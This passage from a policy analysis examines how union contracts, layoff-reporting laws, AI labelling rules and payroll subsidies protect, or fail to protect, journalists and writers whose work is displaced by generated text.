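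The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. The NewsGuild-CWA's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025) says he found that editors had not checked either tool's output and that the policy reports contained "glaring errors". Politico later agreed to shut down the report tool and not to bring back the summaries, according to the NewsGuild-CWA's *VICTORY*.

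The ruling shows that an arbitrator will enforce a notice clause, and that a union can get a tool withdrawn. But it did not concern layoffs, so nobody had to prove that software had taken a particular person's job, which is much harder than proving that a company failed to give notice. The arbitrator also wrote that AI, as Politico used it, "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". Better models would weaken that criticism, but a company with such a clause would still have to give notice.

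The case took about 15 months from the first grievances to the ruling, and negotiations over the remedy took longer. A reporter dismissed at the start of a similar case would probably have found other work or left journalism before the ruling.

### Why screenwriters got more

The Writers Guild of America, the union for US film and television writers, won stronger terms after a 148-day strike in 2023. Under its agreement with the studios, AI cannot count as a writer. A studio cannot require a writer to use AI, and it must tell writers if AI generated any material it gives them. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees.

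The agreement's term on pay is the most useful one for other writers to study. Studios pay less for rewriting a script than for writing one from scratch, so a studio could have generated a bad draft and hired someone to "rewrite" it at the lower rate. The agreement prevents this because a generated draft does not reduce the writer's pay or credit. Content writers have no such rule, so a client who used to pay $100 for an article can offer $40 to repair a generated one. A rule like the guild's would keep the fee at $100.

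The agreement also set minimum numbers of writers for many television series, which addresses the work lost when people still write but employers need fewer of them. But a contract can't make a studio order a series. The guild's western branch reported that television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season. That season included part of the strike and followed cuts in studio spending, so the fall is poor evidence about AI. It does show that strong AI terms don't guarantee work.

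The 2023 agreement ran until 1 May 2026. As with any union contract, its protections continue after it expires only if the union can win them again.

### Protected newsrooms and their rivals

The guild negotiates with nearly all the major studios at once, so one studio can't easily undercut another by generating scripts with language models. Newspapers have no equivalent arrangement. McClatchy negotiates separately with several regional unions, and 13 of its 30 papers have no union.

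Suppose an article earns $60 in advertising. A newsroom required to pay a person $100 to write it loses $40, while a rival that spends $15 on generating and checking it makes $45. The first newsroom will either stop publishing such articles or lose money on them, and its writers may be no better off. This is a serious objection to requiring human writers for weather reports, rewritten news and product guides. It is weaker for reporting on a council meeting that no other outlet attends, because a rival's software has no other coverage to rewrite.

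A unionized paper's rival can also belong to the same company. A contract covering McClatchy's reporters in Tacoma may not apply to the new websites the company plans to fill partly with generated articles. Keierleber reports that executives told staff in November that local journalism was no longer a viable business and the company's survival depended on rebuilding around AI. If they act on that, union papers could lose investment to the non-union websites.

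Managers elsewhere give a different reason for refusing fixed terms. ProPublica's chief product officer, Tyson Evans, said it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026). The New York Times prohibits generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review, but it has resisted putting that rule in a contract. It is reasonable for managers to want flexibility when the technology changes every few months, but unions want the rule in writing because managers could otherwise abandon it just when it began to cost them money.

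Some employers accept narrower limits. Kaste (2026), in *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI, calling for job protections*, reports that the Seattle Times agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union still picketed in September 2026 because copy editors and photographers had no such protection.

### Making employers report AI layoffs

Laws that require employers to report AI's role in layoffs are meant to give workers and legislators better information, but they don't forbid any layoffs. The first results are poor. No employer has yet cited AI in a New York layoff notice (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Over the first eleven months of 2026, US employers publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI, 21% of all the cuts that Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted. New York has roughly 6% of US jobs, so its proportional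 share would be about 8,500 cuts. Some of these would be in layoffs too small to report, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said the state needed clear guidance on what counts and whether an answer is mandatory. He suggested that the checkbox would have little effect without that guidance.

Size thresholds exclude many newsrooms. New York's notice rules generally apply when an employer with at least 50 full-time staff lays off 25 or more people at one site. G/O Media dismissed four people at Gizmodo en Español and the Idaho Statesman lost 13, so neither layoff would have met the 25-person threshold.

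Other states have followed New York. Connecticut's rule took effect in October 2026. In September, California passed a law that requires employers to give notice when AI is responsible for mass layoffs and requires the state to publish a summary every quarter. The law takes effect in July 2027. New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, under which private employers would report how AI affects their workforce. Its supporters were still asking Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it in the summer of 2026, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

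U.S. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. It would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the totals. Members of the House introduced a version in June 2026, and the bill was still pending in early December. Under the Senate bill, employers would also report vacancies they leave unfilled because of AI. That would be valuable, since payroll data suggest that beginners lose out mainly because employers hire fewer of them. But employers would still decide which layoffs and unfilled vacancies to attribute to AI.

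### Labels on generated news

New York's FAIR News Act would require news organisations to disclose when they use AI to produce news. It passed the state Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). As introduced, the bill also required human review and restricted publishers' use of AI as a reason to dismiss journalists or cut their pay. If the final version keeps those restrictions and Governor Hochul signs it, they could protect journalists who have no union.

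Hochul appears not to have decided on the FAIR News Act by early December. In November she vetoed a different bill, which would have made AI companies warn users about possible errors. Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, reports that she thought it too broad and a possible violation of free speech. The FAIR News Act is narrower, but it would require newspapers to print labels, which raises its own free-speech problem. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* calls the Act unworkable and says it would burden the smallest outlets most. Small newspapers published the largest share of generated text in the 2025 audit, so their readers would also learn the most from labels.

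Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, anyone who publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI produced it. The rule makes an exception if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore replace a writer, have an editor check the generated text and publish it without a label. Publishers have little reason under this rule to keep writers, though it does encourage them to keep editors.

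Labels would protect writing jobs only if readers avoided labelled articles. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) tested AI labels on nearly 5,000 people in the US and Britain. People rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, but the effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline false. The experiment measured opinions about headlines, and people who come from a search engine for a quick answer may not care who wrote it.

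An AI label that drove away a modest share of readers would not change a publisher's decision to generate articles. Suppose an article gets 10,000 visits and earns $20 per thousand, or $200, and generating it saves $85 compared with paying a writer. If the label drives away 5% of readers, the publisher loses $10 and is still $75 better off. Paying a writer would make financial sense only if the label drove away more than 42% of readers. Subscribers might react more strongly, since they can cancel.

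### Paying publishers to keep journalists

A payroll subsidy makes a reporter cheaper to keep. Canada introduced a tax credit for written news in 2019 and in 2023 raised it to 35% of the first C$85,000 of a journalist's salary. The credit is refundable, so a publisher gets the money even if it owes no tax. A reporter on C$70,000 costs the publisher C$45,500 after the credit. The rate was due to return to 25% in January 2027, which would raise that cost to C$52,500.

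New York's scheme pays half of the first $50,000 of a journalist's wages, up to $300,000 for each business, from a budget of $30 million a year. Twelve reporters on $50,000 are enough to reach the limit, so a newspaper with 20 could dismiss eight without losing any of the subsidy.

Subsidies also pay for jobs that would have existed anyway. Suppose a newspaper with 12 reporters receives $300,000. The table shows what the state spends for each job it saves.

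| Reporters the paper would have kept without the credit | Jobs saved | Cost per job saved |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | No jobs saved |
| 10 | 2 | $150,000 |
| 6 | 6 | $50,000 |

Neither government appears to have published a comparison showing how many journalists' jobs its credit has saved. Canada's original credit seems to have been too small to rescue a publisher in serious trouble. In September 2023, four years after the credit began, Metroland Media Group stopped printing about 70 community papers and cut roughly 600 jobs.

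Research on hiring subsidies in other industries is mixed. Neumark and Grijalva (2017), in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*, found that most types of credit had no positive effect on job growth in US states. Refundable credits did better, especially in recessions, as did credits that a state could reclaim if the jobs did not appear. New York could set a similar condition by paying only publishers that kept their newsrooms at a set size.

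The best argument for these credits is that towns benefit from having a reporter watch the council, and that benefit doesn't depend on AI. A state that wanted to protect it would pay for reporting on local government rather than for every newsroom job, and would not need to know why a publisher was considering cutting a job.

### Writers whom these measures miss

Like freelance content writers, screenwriters move from project to project, but studios hire them as employees, so they can bargain through a union. US competition law generally treats independent contractors as separate businesses, so if 500 freelance content writers agreed to refuse editing jobs below $100, they could face a price-fixing case. In 2022, the European Commission issued guidelines that allow some self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively, for example when they work alongside employees or depend mostly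 on one client.

Most of the other measures are also designed for employees or newsrooms. Canada's tax credit, for example, covers only employees who work at least 26 hours a week on average and spend most of their time producing news.

| Measure | Staff reporter | In-house copywriter | Freelance content writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsroom union contract | If the newsroom has one | No | Rarely |
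| Layoff notice | If the layoff is large enough | If the layoff is large enough | No |
| News labels | Indirectly | No | Only when writing for news outlets |
| Payroll credit | If the publisher qualifies | No | No |

New York's Freelance Isn't Free Act requires a written contract for freelance work worth $800 or more, and payment within 30 days of completion unless the contract sets another date. This helps a writer whose client won't pay, but it doesn't stop the client from giving the next job to a chatbot. A writer could try to negotiate a month's notice, which would be worth $750 from a client who buys $9,000 of articles a year. But a client who can generate the same articles for cents has little reason to agree.
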